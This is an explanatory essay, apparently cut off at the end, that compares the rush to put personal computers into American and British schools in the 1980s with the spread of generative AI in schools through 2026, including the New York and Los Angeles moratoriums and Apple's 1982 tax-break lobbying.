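# Personal Computers in Schools and the Rush to Deploy AI in Education: A Historical Comparison

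## How did personal computers get into classrooms?

Schools in the United States and Britain began buying personal computers in large numbers at the end of the 1970s. These small machines, then called microcomputers, ran on a single-chip processor and were cheap enough for a school or a well-off family to own one. Within ten years nearly every American public school had at least one, and by 2000 there was one for every five pupils. Manufacturers, governments and parents urged schools to buy computers, and schools mostly did so before working out what to use them for.

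Since 2022, generative AI (software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, code or images on request) has similarly spread through schools, and faster than the microcomputer did. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States suspended much of their pupils' use of it. Nobody in 1983 could look up how computers would affect children's learning, but researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence, which makes the microcomputer episode a useful, if imperfect, guide to the current one. That episode also bears on the common claim that an invention changes how people do things only after it has become profitable.

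### Two ideas from the 1960s

People were arguing about what school computers were for well before ordinary schools could afford them. Computers in the 1960s were large and very expensive, so universities spread the cost by time-sharing. Many people typed at terminals (a keyboard with a printer or a screen) connected by telephone lines to one central machine, which served each person in turn for a fraction of a second. Two American universities used government grants to build early time-sharing systems for education. *Computer Lessons*, an online history of the subject, recounts that the builders of the two systems had very different goals.

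The University of Illinois built a system called PLATO, in which the computer was meant to act as the teacher. PLATO descended from the "teaching machines" that the psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted in the 1950s, which showed a pupil one item at a time and moved on only after a correct answer. One critic called them "expensive page turners". But later versions of PLATO could jump to a different part of the lesson instead of following a fixed order, or let a student work in a simulated chemistry laboratory. In this approach, which educators called computer-assisted instruction, software presents the material, sets exercises and responds to the pupil's answers. It kept the existing curriculum and changed only the pace, since each child would in effect have a private tutor.

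Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher and early champion of computer instruction, argued in the educators' magazine Kappan in 1968 that computers would make schooling more personal because pupils would no longer have to advance at the same pace. Richard Barrett was less hopeful in the same issue. He calculated that if schools became 3% more effective every year, they would be more than twice as effective after 25 years (1.03^25 ≈ 2.1), which he thought would be a revolution. People who expected that much from a single electronic tool, he warned, would risk being disappointed by smaller gains that were still worth having.

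The other idea, that students should learn about the computer itself, came from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz ran Dartmouth's time-sharing system like a library with open shelves, and wrote the programming language BASIC so that any undergraduate could use it. A BASIC program is a numbered list of short commands in near-English (PRINT, INPUT, GOTO), and a beginner can write a working one in an afternoon. Kemeny's reasons were as much political as practical, since he expected computers to affect every business and most private lives soon. He wrote in 1966 that the outcome would depend on whether the people in charge understood the machines or would "blindly trust the people who run the machines". Arthur Luehrmann, a Dartmouth colleague, made a similar case in 1972 by imagining a school that used writing to deliver lessons but never taught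 anyone to write. He wanted students to become "masters of computing, not merely its subjects". Luehrmann also coined the term "computer literacy", whose meaning educators disputed for most of the 1980s.

In practice, schools mixed the two ideas almost from the start. In 1965 University High, the University of Minnesota's laboratory school in Minneapolis, connected to Dartmouth's system by long-distance telephone, with a grant from the General Electric Foundation to cover the calls. The system was meant to give future leaders command of the computer, but the school soon used it to drill teenagers in mathematics.

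### Minnesota moves from terminals to the Apple II

Minnesota adopted school computing more thoroughly than any other state. It had a computer industry (Honeywell, Control Data and Sperry Univac all operated around Minneapolis, and IBM had a large plant in Rochester), a big university in Minneapolis, and voters who tolerated experiments in education. The career of Dale LaFrenz, a University High teacher who later ran the state's programme, connects Minnesota's school computing to Dartmouth's work. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Dale Eugene Lafrenz, MECC CEO* (1995), LaFrenz describes the early use of BASIC over the telephone, then the formation of TIES, a cooperative through which school districts around Minneapolis and Saint Paul ran their own time-sharing system.

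In 1973 the state legislature extended the TIES model to all of Minnesota and set up the Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium, or MECC. The aim was to give a child in a farming town the same chance to use a computer as a child in the suburbs. MECC leased telephone lines to distant districts, helped schools buy and maintain terminals, and collected a library of programs. According to *An Apple (II) for Teacher*, a companion history to *Computer Lessons*, 84% of the state's public-school pupils used the network in some way in the 1974–75 school year.

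MECC's reach was remarkable, but each user got very little computer time. Its main system had about 150,000 users by the late 1970s, most of them pupils, and could handle only about 400 at once. If all 400 places were busy for eight hours on each of 22 school days a month, the system would provide about 70,000 hours of computer time, or a little under half an hour per user. In *Reflections on educational computing* (1984), Kenneth Brumbaugh, one of MECC's first employees and later its director, described trying to serve 2,000 terminals through 448 connections, on a computer that was not designed for that kind of work.

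Microcomputers ended the wait for time on a shared computer. Brumbaugh first had one at home when a colleague delivered a Tandy TRS-80. Brumbaugh stayed up most of the night with it and concluded that school computing was about to change radically. MECC studied the available machines in 1978 and in October chose the Apple II as the state's main classroom microcomputer. Brumbaugh explained the choice in an advertisement for Apple (1979), saying that terminals meant high telephone bills and limited access, while an Apple gave a school its own computer for roughly the price of a terminal. The advertisement is not neutral evidence, but its complaint about access fits the arithmetic above. The Apple could also fetch programs from the central computer by telephone, so schools could keep what they had built up over the years.

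It is less clear why Apple won over its rivals. Radio Shack (Tandy's chain of shops) and Commodore could both have charged less. *An Apple (II) for Teacher* gives colour graphics and a good disk drive as likely reasons, though it found no source that states MECC's own. LaFrenz recalled that the other manufacturers paid little attention to the details of the contract. As Brumbaugh recalled it, Apple's bid reached the state's procurement office just 75 seconds before the deadline. By late 1984, schools and colleges in Minnesota had obtained more than 10,000 Apples through MECC.

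MECC did more than negotiate a discount. The Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium (1982) listed the support it had planned for the first year of Apples:

- buying, installing, maintaining and documenting the machines;
- training people to run them, to use the programs and to write their own;
- finding, converting or writing programs, and distributing them;
- answering questions when something went wrong.

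The effect on adoption was large. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota pioneers the use of computers in classrooms*, 63.4% of Minnesota's schools had at least one microcomputer in the autumn of 1982, the highest share of any state. The national figure was 29.6%.

### The rush of the early 1980s

Some states copied Minnesota, with Colorado and Wyoming becoming MECC's partners and Iowa and Illinois forming their own consortia. Elsewhere, computers often arrived before anyone had a plan for them. The market researcher Charles Blaschke recalled in Compute!'s *Computers In The Classroom* (1987) that only seven states had an official policy on school computers in 1980. Parents wanted their children to have the opportunity, so schools bought their first machines even though, in Blaschke's words, "they didn't know exactly how to put them to work". Enthusiastic individual teachers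 did much of the early work, and Apple's donations to schools also helped.

Pupils were keen as well. Education Week's *Number of Computers in Schools Doubles* (1984) reported a survey in which about 1,000 teenagers ranked computer courses only slightly behind mathematics and English in importance. One in six hoped for a job involving computers.

Schools also came under political pressure. In April 1983 a commission appointed by the US education secretary published *A Nation at Risk*, which warned of "a rising tide of mediocrity" in American schools and linked it to competition from countries such as Japan. The commission wanted every high-school graduate to have taken half a year of computer science, alongside English, mathematics, science and social studies. The report did not start the rush, since nearly a third of public schools already had a microcomputer in 1982. But it made computers,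 which keen teachers and anxious parents already wanted, something a respectable school was expected to have.

The best figures for these years come from Market Data Retrieval, a research firm that telephoned every school district in the country and then wrote to some 80,000 schools. *Schools Bought Record Number of Computers in 1984* (Chion-Kenney, 1985) reports the firm's finding that 18.2% of public schools had a microcomputer for teaching in 1981, 30% in 1982, 68.4% in 1983 and 85.1% in 1984. In both 1983 and 1984, more than half of the schools that still had no computer got one. Public schools had 325,000 machines in 1983 and 570,000 in 1984.

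In 1984, 82.2% of elementary schools and 93.1% of high schools had at least one computer. Only 8% of American households did, according to *An Apple (II) for Teacher*. Most children therefore first used a computer at school, whereas pupils tended to first use chatbots outside school.

A second firm, TALMIS, estimated the 1984 total at 629,700 based on a sample of about 500 schools, but its figure included some 40,000 machines that schools used for administration. Without those, the two estimates differ by less than 4%. Later estimates diverge more, ranging from 1.2 million to 1.7 million for public schools in 1988. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single estimate.

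### One computer in the building

Early figures counted a school as having computers if it had one, so they suggest more access than an ordinary pupil would have had. *Third of Students, Fourth of Teachers Have Access to Computers* (Chion-Kenney, 1985) summarised the first findings of a 1985 survey of more than 2,000 schools by the sociologist Henry Jay Becker of Johns Hopkins University. American schools had about a million computers, which 15 million pupils and 500,000 teachers used, but only a quarter of schools had enough for half a class to use at the same time. Two years earlier, the median number of computers in a school had been four.

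The number of pupils per computer is therefore the more telling measure. The Office of Technology Assessment (1988), the US Congress's research body on technology, reported in *Interactive Technology in Today's Classrooms* that there were 92.3 pupils per computer in 1983 and 30.8 in 1987. If pupils took equal turns over a 30-hour school week, each pupil's share rose from about 20 minutes a week to just under an hour. The office estimated that in the late 1980s, pupils who used computers at all did so for about an hour a week. This was many times what a Minnesota pupil could get from a shared terminal, but still a very small part of their time in school.

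Access also varied widely around the average, both between schools and between states. Small schools had more computers per pupil than big ones. Minority pupils had worse access than white pupils because they were more likely to attend large city schools, although the gap narrowed as the last schools without computers bought some.

In the 1990s the number of pupils per computer kept falling, and schools began connecting to the internet. A later study by the same office, reported in Education Week (1995), counted 5.8 million computers, or one for every nine pupils. Most teachers still felt they had too little training to use them. According to federal statistics in American School & University's *Market Watch*, 35% of public schools had some connection to the internet in 1994, and 98% did in 2000. As with the first computers, access reached most classrooms years after it reached the building.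 The share of classrooms and other teaching rooms with a connection was 3% in 1994 and 77% in 2000.

| Year | Pupils per computer, US public schools | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 92.3 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 1984 | 63.5 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 1985 | 45.5 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 1986 | 36.5 | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 1987 | 30.8 | Office of Technology Assessment |
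| 1995 | 9 | Education Week |
| 2000 | 5 | American School & University |

### Britain did the same thing with more direction from the centre

Britain, like the United States, rushed to put computers in schools. The Cambridge firm Acorn built the BBC Micro to accompany a television series about computing on the BBC, the national broadcaster, and the machine went on sale at the end of 1981. The government offered to pay half the price of a school's first computer if the school chose it from a short approved list. The offer began with secondary schools, and the government extended it to primary schools in 1982.

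By the end of November 1984, just under 26,000 of an estimated 27,000 primary schools had applied for the subsidy, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). The subsidy started the buying, but the minister described the government's money as a small proportion of the total because schools had bought many more machines with their own funds.

British ratios were fairly close to American ones. TES's *Behind the hardware* gives 107 pupils per computer in primary schools and 60 in secondary schools in 1984, against 79 and 52 in American elementary and high schools that year. By 1994 the British figures were 18 and 10. Over roughly the same decade, according to Hansard's *computers in schools*, the average English secondary school went from 13 computers to 85, and the average primary school from fewer than two to about ten. Britain had a national scheme, while the United States left the matter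 to thousands of local districts, yet they ended up with similar ratios. This suggests that falling prices and the general mood mattered more than policy, though two countries are a small sample.

### How to tell whether a technology helped

Becker, who had counted the computers in schools, told a conference in the summer of 1985 that the effort to obtain computers and train teachers was moving faster than agreement on how best to use the machines. Becker said that experiments on whether computers were effective would matter more than further surveys of how many there were.

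Experiments are necessary because simply comparing test scores in schools with and without computers is misleading. In 1984, 91.7% of schools in affluent areas had a microcomputer, compared with 74.4% of schools in poor areas. Schools with computers would therefore have had higher scores, but some, and perhaps all, of the difference would have come from pupils' home backgrounds.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the technology at random. Researchers might recruit 40 schools, draw lots to choose 20 that will receive computers, and let the other 20 carry on as before. Rich and poor schools, and good and bad teachers, should then be spread roughly equally between the two groups. If the groups' scores differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the researchers can credit the difference to the whole package the schools received, which may include new software, extra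 training or additional lessons as well as the computers.

Different trials use different tests, and a gain of 5 points means little until one knows how widely the scores vary. Researchers therefore convert gains into effect sizes:

effect size = (average score with the technology − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. On a test with the usual bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average. Suppose the SD is 20 points and pupils with computers average 5 points more than the others. The effect size is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25 SD. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, ahead of 60 pupils in 100. On a test with an SD of 10, the same 5-point difference would be 0.5 SD.

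The size of the trial also matters. With 100 pupils in each group, a measured gain of 5 points on the first test is compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about zero to 10 points. With 400 in each group, the range narrows to roughly 2 to 8 points. These figures assume the lottery assigned pupils one by one. If it assigned whole schools, the trial needs more pupils for the same precision, because children who share teachers and a neighbourhood tend to have similar scores.

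## How did AI get into schools, and how does that differ?

Microcomputers reached most American public schools within a few years in the early 1980s, which was fast for a machine that each school had to obtain, install and find a room for. Generative AI could reach pupils without any of this work by schools. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, pupils could use it immediately on a phone or home computer, and several large school districts at first tried to keep it out.

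### Bans, then adoption

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the next month, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon banned it too. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, attributes the bans to worries that the chatbot could complete many assignments from a simple prompt and that children could learn to use it much faster than their teachers.

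The bans lasted only months. By May 2023 David Banks, then head of New York's schools, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was looking into a more permissive policy. The blocks covered only the schools' networks, so pupils could still use a chatbot to do their homework at home.

Over the next three years, chatbots moved into software that schools already used. Google, by far the largest supplier of education technology to American schools, opened its Gemini chatbot to teenagers with personal accounts in November 2023. In June 2024, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024), Google made Gemini free on school accounts for pupils aged 13 and over and let administrators decide whether to switch it on.

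Los Angeles was one of the first districts to ban ChatGPT but later became fairly keen on AI. In March 2024 it launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed. Before its latest policy change, the district let pupils aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they had taken lessons in digital citizenship and read its rules, according to K-12 Dive.

In August 2026 Google opened Gemini to pupils of all ages inside Google Classroom, the software many teachers use to set and collect work. Previously, only users aged 18 and over could use it there. The new Gemini tab could turn course materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, and help with mathematics and writing assignments. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the tab appeared only in districts that already let pupils use the Gemini app or a related tool,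 Gemini Notebook. Google pointed out that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time, but the principal of one Ohio high school learned of the change from a news story.

Google's competitors were more cautious about age. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default on pupils' accounts, and a district can turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, but it runs on personal accounts, and OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes pupils. Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot, Claude.

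### How many pupils use it?

Four in five American high-school and college students use AI for schoolwork, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data about AI. *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its chapter on education. The figure is only a rough guide to schools because it includes college students and leaves out younger children. The same chapter includes a 2025 survey of university students that put American use of generative AI at 67%. These surveys support the claim that most older pupils use AI, but not a much more exact estimate.

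The Index lists finding sources (51%), editing or revising essays (50%) and brainstorming (50%) as the main uses of AI among American high-school students. Some of this is ordinary study, and some is close to having the work done for them. Forty-seven per cent of students had wanted to use AI for a task but were not sure that the rules permitted it.

Their teachers were often no better informed. Only half of middle and high schools had an AI policy, and 6% of teachers in those with a policy called it clear. If teachers are spread evenly between schools with and without a policy, about 3% work under AI rules they find clear. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported in September that more than half of teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI, and 55% said pupils mostly used it as a shortcut to avoid work. Yet at least 37 states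 had official guidance on AI by then, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026).

In these surveys, researchers ask pupils how they use AI, because there are no longer machines to count. The counts of the 1980s showed how many computers schools owned but very little about how pupils used them. Pupils who suspect that their school would call their AI use cheating have a reason to underreport it.

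### New York and Los Angeles call a halt

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year.

New York's decision ended months of public argument. In March the district had proposed a traffic-light scheme that sorted uses of AI by risk. Almost everything a pupil might do with AI was rated yellow, which left individual teachers to decide whether to allow it. After parents protested, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer.

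The Los Angeles school board voted unanimously in June to limit pupils' screen time, and senior administrators then added a moratorium on AI on their own authority. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, describes board members' surprise at learning of the moratorium at the first meeting of their new committee on AI. One of them, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the moratorium but was uncomfortable that the board had never authorised it.

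The New York and Los Angeles policies differ a good deal. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) and the district's policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools), set out the New York rules. Los Angeles officials explained theirs to the board's committee.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils affected | Nearly 600,000, from age two to eighth grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in every grade |
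| What the policy stops | Software in which pupils themselves use generative AI | Pupils' use of generative AI on district-owned devices |
| High schools | Two 45-minute lessons on AI, five pilots for up to 50,000 pupils, and supervised use in career courses | The same block as in other grades |
| Teachers | May use AI for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading | May use AI on district devices |

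New York's high schools have only a little more freedom to use AI than its primary schools. The 600,000 younger pupils make up two-thirds of enrolment, which leaves roughly 300,000 in high school. The pilots can reach at most about one in six of these high school pupils, and most of the rest will get 90 minutes of teaching about AI in the whole year. Pupils in the pilots will use Quill, a program for practising reading and writing, for 15 minutes a week, and Edia, which coaches them through mathematics problems, for 20. None of the five programs is a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

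Both districts have also turned against screens more broadly. New York recommends no more than 30 minutes of individual screen time a day in grades three to five, or two and a half hours a week. That limit is still more than twice the computer time available to an average pupil in 1987, when schools were trying hard to increase it.

### What the moratoriums leave open

New York has promised to study the results. The Technology in Schools Coalition, an advisory group of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts, is to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani calls the current policy "by design a finite one-year policy".

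The group may not learn much by then. The younger grades all stopped using AI at once, so there are no similar New York children still using it to compare them with. High schools apply to join the pilots, and those that apply will probably have keener teachers, so comparing them with the rest would repeat the mistake of comparing schools with and without computers in 1984. Choosing among the applicants by lottery would help, but the district has so far promised only a "limited evaluation plan". Fifteen minutes a week is also so little that any effect on learning by April would be hard to detect.

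In Los Angeles, the largest gap is pupils' own phones and laptops. The district's chief academic officer told the committee that it did not yet have a policy on them. Its technology head said the district could track AI use on a pupil's own device if the pupil had logged in with a school account, but pupils can easily avoid doing so. A committee is to recommend rules for later years (Sequeira, 2026, *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*).

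Parents and teachers had campaigned for restrictions in both cities. In New York, the AI Moratorium Coalition, an alliance of teachers, pupils and parents, wanted a complete halt. So did the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, whose representative, Haimson, told News 12 in June that there should be no AI in classrooms until pupils had rigorous protections. In Los Angeles, members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens went to the committee meeting with speeches demanding a moratorium, but had to rewrite them when they heard that they already had one.

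The New York campaigners called the policy a step in the right direction, but they object to the pilots, the loose limits on staff and the lack of measures for judging AI tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that the next policy should set tighter limits on high-school pupils' use of AI, because teenagers are especially vulnerable and may turn to chatbots for something like therapy.

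Others think the restrictions go too far or focus on the wrong things. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, told Axios that sweeping bans could remove tools that help pupils with special needs and those learning English. New York has made exceptions for both groups, so this objection is stronger against bans that don't. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, credited the mayor with listening to all sides but wanted high-school pupils to have AI career tools for more than an hour a week. Michael Mulgrew, president of the New York teachers' union, liked the screen limits but said the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered". He wanted the city to demand safeguards from suppliers before buying, so teachers would not have to work out afterwards whether a product fitted the rules. EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found experts and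 pupils similarly divided over the Los Angeles policy.

Together, these restrictions cover just under a million pupils, or about 2% of the roughly 50 million in American public schools. Smaller districts in five other states, including Texas and Minnesota, have restricted or blocked chatbots, Sequeira reports, and about half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium. But most districts have avoided outright bans.

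### Google ties its search engine to AI

Both moratoriums were still in force at the start of December 2026, but a decision by Google had made them harder to run. On 3 November the company said that schools would be able to turn each of its tools on or off separately, and that Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Google Search would stay off until an administrator turned them on. *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that AI is now part of Search, so a school that refuses AI altogether will also lose Google Search. Google plans to start these changes in January 2027, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*.

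The change does give schools some control they lacked. In August, Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* had criticized Google for not letting parents, pupils or administrators turn off the AI in Google Search. That AI completed all 180 homework assignments that testers gave it. A school that switched off Gemini but allowed Search for research could therefore still have given its pupils an AI that would do their homework.

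Critics objected that schools would have to give up too much to use the new switch. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, advised schools to turn off the AI and find another search engine. The Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*). Four days later Kelly Gonez, a member of its school board, called the announcement an attempt "to really hold school districts hostage". The district has reportedly been using another company's app to block the AI summaries in Google's results (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

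### How AI's way in differs from the computer's

In 1984 a school had computers only if it took steps to get them, whereas in 2026 even a school that did nothing had AI, because its pupils carried it on their phones and its suppliers had built it into their products. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute said that the Gemini release "defaults to adoption rather than permission". Most other differences between the two episodes follow from this difference in how the technology reached schools.

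The clearest example of the difference is where children first encountered the technology. Few homes had a computer in 1984, so a school could decide how most of its pupils used one. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal who heard about the Gemini release from the news, kept the chatbot turned off because most of the teachers had no training in it. He told Jiang that nearly all the pupils had it on their phones anyway.

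Cost used to slow things down as well. A school board that had to pay for computers and find room for them had an occasion to ask what they were for, though many boards didn't ask. The board doesn't review a free chatbot or a new feature in a program the school bought years ago. New York found AI in so many of its existing programs that it is disabling the AI features in more than 38 of them, or dropping the programs. One council member, Lincoln Restler, said that dozens of parents had complained the year before about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. He said the school's teachers and principal hadn't wanted the programs either.

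The earlier rush to put computers in schools helped make the AI rush possible. Schools spent decades buying computers and connecting them to the internet, and many now lend pupils Chromebooks, inexpensive laptops that run Google's software. Google says 150 million pupils and teachers worldwide use Google Classroom. Google could therefore offer a chatbot to a very large number of children through a software update, whereas Apple had to deliver each computer.

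AI products also change faster than early school computers did. Minnesota picked the Apple II in 1978 and was still supplying it to schools in 1984. A classroom Apple did the same things each year unless somebody bought new programs for it, so what a teacher learned about it stayed useful for some time. Google's rules for pupils changed in August 2026 and will change again in January 2027, both within a single school year for many districts. When New York's advisory group reports in April, some of the products it is judging may no longer work as they did in September.

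Organised parents have also changed sides. In the early 1980s parents pressed schools to buy computers so that their children would not miss out, but in 2026 campaigning parents filled public meetings to demand that schools stop using AI. Campaigners are not typical parents, but *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (Margetta Morgan, 2026) also reports widespread concern in a May 2026 poll of more than 2,000 registered voters. The title shows the sympathies of the Century Foundation, the think tank that commissioned the poll, though it hired an outside polling firm, Morning Consult.

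### Can a school still decide?

Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, calls generative AI an "arrival technology", meaning one that pupils bring into school before the school has chosen it. When a school adopts a technology, staff can try it out and train teachers before giving it to pupils. With an arrival technology, the school writes its rules and trains its teachers while pupils are already using it.

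The term fits ChatGPT in 2022 very well, and it also fits some older software. Jabari Brisport, a New York state senator and former mathematics teacher, recalled when Photomath arrived, some years before ChatGPT. The app let pupils photograph a problem and get the answer with all the steps written out. Brisport said teachers had to deal with it on their own because the district gave them no guidance.

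The term fits Gemini in Google Classroom less well, because a supplier added it to software the school had already chosen. Reich objected that this release made districts decide almost at once, so they were managing change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it." A school has no contract covering the AI on a pupil's phone, but it does have contracts with its software suppliers and can threaten to leave them. New York is doing so. Ailish Brady, an adviser to the mayor, said the city would drop any product if the supplier could not turn off its AI. With some 900,000 pupils, New York can expect suppliers to listen in a way that a small district in Ohio cannot, though even New York may struggle to replace Google.

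A school can still decide whether to allow AI on its own devices, but enforcing that decision takes work. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, judges that turning generative AI off across a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible. Blocking nine out of ten AI tools would still make AI less convenient, which may be enough to change what most pupils do in a lesson.

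Schools can also restrict phones, at least during the school day. In 2025, New York State approved a ban on pupils' use of mobile phones in schools. Phones were also an arrival technology, and schools tolerated them for years before lawmakers acted. If staff enforce both rules, a twelve-year-old in New York will have little chance to use a chatbot at school.

After that the school has almost no say. A pupil with a phone or laptop at home can use whatever the family allows, and neither city's moratorium changes this. The school can still decide how much homework to set and how much of a pupil's grade should depend on work that no teacher saw them do.

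## Who pushed each technology on schools, and at what price?

In the 1980s, schools bought most of their computers, but manufacturers also gave some away. In the most ambitious plan, Apple's chairman, Steve Jobs, wanted to give every American school a free computer. Apple could afford this only if a special tax law shifted most of the cost to taxpayers. AI companies now make schools similar offers without needing such a law.

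### The Apple bill

Education Week reported in March 1982 that a chance conversation with Jobs on a plane had inspired Pete Stark, a Democratic congressman from California, to propose a tax break for companies that gave computers to schools. Reed adds in *The Apple Bill and the Tandy Bill* that Apple's director of taxes helped draft the proposal.

A company that donated its own products could normally deduct from its taxable income only what they cost to make. In 1981 Congress had made an exception for scientific equipment that companies gave to universities for research. The donor could deduct the cost plus half the difference between the cost and the market value, up to twice the cost. Stark's bill offered the same terms for computers donated to schools.

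Suppose a computer costs $500 to make and has a market value of $1,500. At the 46% corporate tax rate of the time, the sums for one donated machine are:

deduction = $500 + ½ × ($1,500 − $500) = $1,000

tax saved = 46% × $1,000 = $460

cost to the maker = $500 − $460 = $40

With an ordinary deduction of $500, the maker would save $230 in tax, and the gift would cost it $270. The bill would therefore have shifted another $230 of the cost of each machine from the maker to taxpayers, leaving the maker paying 8% of the production cost.

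Bob Dole, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, asked Jobs in writing whether a "partner" in such a deal shouldn't bear more of the burden. The committee's *Tax Treatment of Interest and Dividends, Charitable Contributions of Certain Inventory* (1982), the record of a hearing that May, includes Jobs's answer. Jobs wrote that warranty, interest, support and administration would add between $193 and $243 per machine, and that none of this qualified for the extra deduction. After ordinary tax relief, those costs come to between $104 and $131, so each gift would have cost Apple about $145 to $170 in total. Jobs put the cost of the whole programme at more than $12 million, about a fifth of Apple's expected profit for the year.

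Thirteen years later, in Computerwoche's *Steve Jobs interview*, Jobs recalled that a company using the tax break would "lose about ten percent", and that Apple would have spent $10 million instead of $100 million. He remembered Apple's share fairly well, since 10% is close to the 8% above and $10 million is near his 1982 estimates. But he overstated how much the bill would have saved Apple. Making 100,000 machines at $500 each would have cost $50 million, and the ordinary deduction would already have cut that to $27 million.

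### Who opposed it

The strongest opposition came from the Treasury. John Chapoton, its assistant secretary for tax policy, told the senators that the government would in effect be buying computers at cost without first asking whether schools needed something else more. He saw no reason to favour computers over books. He also objected that manufacturers would choose which schools benefited, and could pick those where parents were likely to buy the same machine for home. Since donors could also expect service contracts and later sales, he thought there was "very little charity left" in the gift. In response to the worry about rich schools, Jobs suggested a limit of one computer per school from each manufacturer.

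Some of Apple's competitors disliked the bill too. Adam Osborne, whose company made portable computers, wrote to Dole that only Apple was at the right stage of growth to use a temporary tax break. He thought there was something bogus about a benefactor who merely managed to "channel tax dollars into his program of donations". Jobs had told the hearing to expect letters of support from Tandy and Atari within about a week, but Tandy came out against the bill. As Reed recounts, Tandy objected that a donor could claim the deduction without supplying software or training, and called it "a massive subsidy of one of America's most profitable industries". The National Education Association, the larger of the two national teachers' unions, also opposed the bill. According to *An Apple (II) for Teacher*, the only other computer-industry witness to speak for it was the head of Hewlett-Packard's charitable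 arm.

The House passed it anyway in September 1982, by 323 votes to 62. By then people were calling it the "Apple bill" because Apple had promoted it so widely (White, 1982, *2 Bills To Promote Science Education Advance in House*).

The Senate Finance Committee then made the bill much less attractive to Apple. According to the committee's report, *Computer Equipment Contribution Act of 1982* (1982), the amended bill capped the deduction at 150% of cost, limited any one state to 15% of a company's gifts, and reserved at least a third of the gifts for schools where family incomes were well below the national average.

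The committee also insisted that donors act out of "disinterested generosity". This requirement mattered because in 1971 a court had refused a sewing-machine maker a charitable deduction for discounts to schools, finding that the discounts were meant mainly to win customers for the company's own brand. Jobs had told Dole that Apple could go ahead only if Congress ruled out a challenge on those grounds, but the committee kept the test.

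The full Senate never voted on the bill. Stark tried again in 1983, but by then Tandy had its own bill, introduced by Jim Wright, the congressman for the company's home city of Fort Worth. Tandy's bill allowed a smaller deduction and required donors to supply software and teacher training. It also required two disk drives of a size that Tandy's newest computer had and the Apple II did not. None of the competing bills became law.

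| Version | Deduction on a $500 computer | Tax saved at 46% | Cost left to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $500 | $230 | $270 |
| Tandy bill, 1983 (up to 125% of cost) | $625 | $287.50 | $212.50 |
| Senate committee, 1982 (up to 150%) | $750 | $345 | $155 |
| House, 1982 (up to 200%) | $1,000 | $460 | $40 |

### Kids Can't Wait

While lobbying Congress, Apple also lobbied California, because it paid a lot of tax there, and in September 1982 the state granted the tax break that Congress would not. From January 1983 to June 1984, a company that gave computer equipment to a Californian school could claim a tax credit worth 25% of the equipment's market value. A credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size because it comes straight off the tax bill.

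Apple's Kids Can't Wait programme offered an Apple IIe with a screen, a disk drive and the programming language Logo to each of about 9,250 schools, leaving out only those with fewer than 100 pupils. *9,250 Apples for the teacher* (Uston, 1983) reports that Apple projected a cost of $5.2 million before tax and a tax credit of about $4 million, leaving Apple to pay roughly $1 million. The total cost would be about $560 per school, of which California would pay $430 and Apple $130. Uston compared Apple's net cost with the $21 million the machines would have fetched in shops and called it a 95% reduction. It is more useful to compare it with the $5.2 million Apple actually spent, about three-quarters of which the state paid.

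Other companies could claim the same credit, but few did so on a large scale. Education Week's *Computers Column* (1985) published a tally by Judith Hubner, who worked for a commission on industrial innovation under Jerry Brown, the former governor who had signed the law.

| Maker | Computers donated in California | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 9,000 | 83% |
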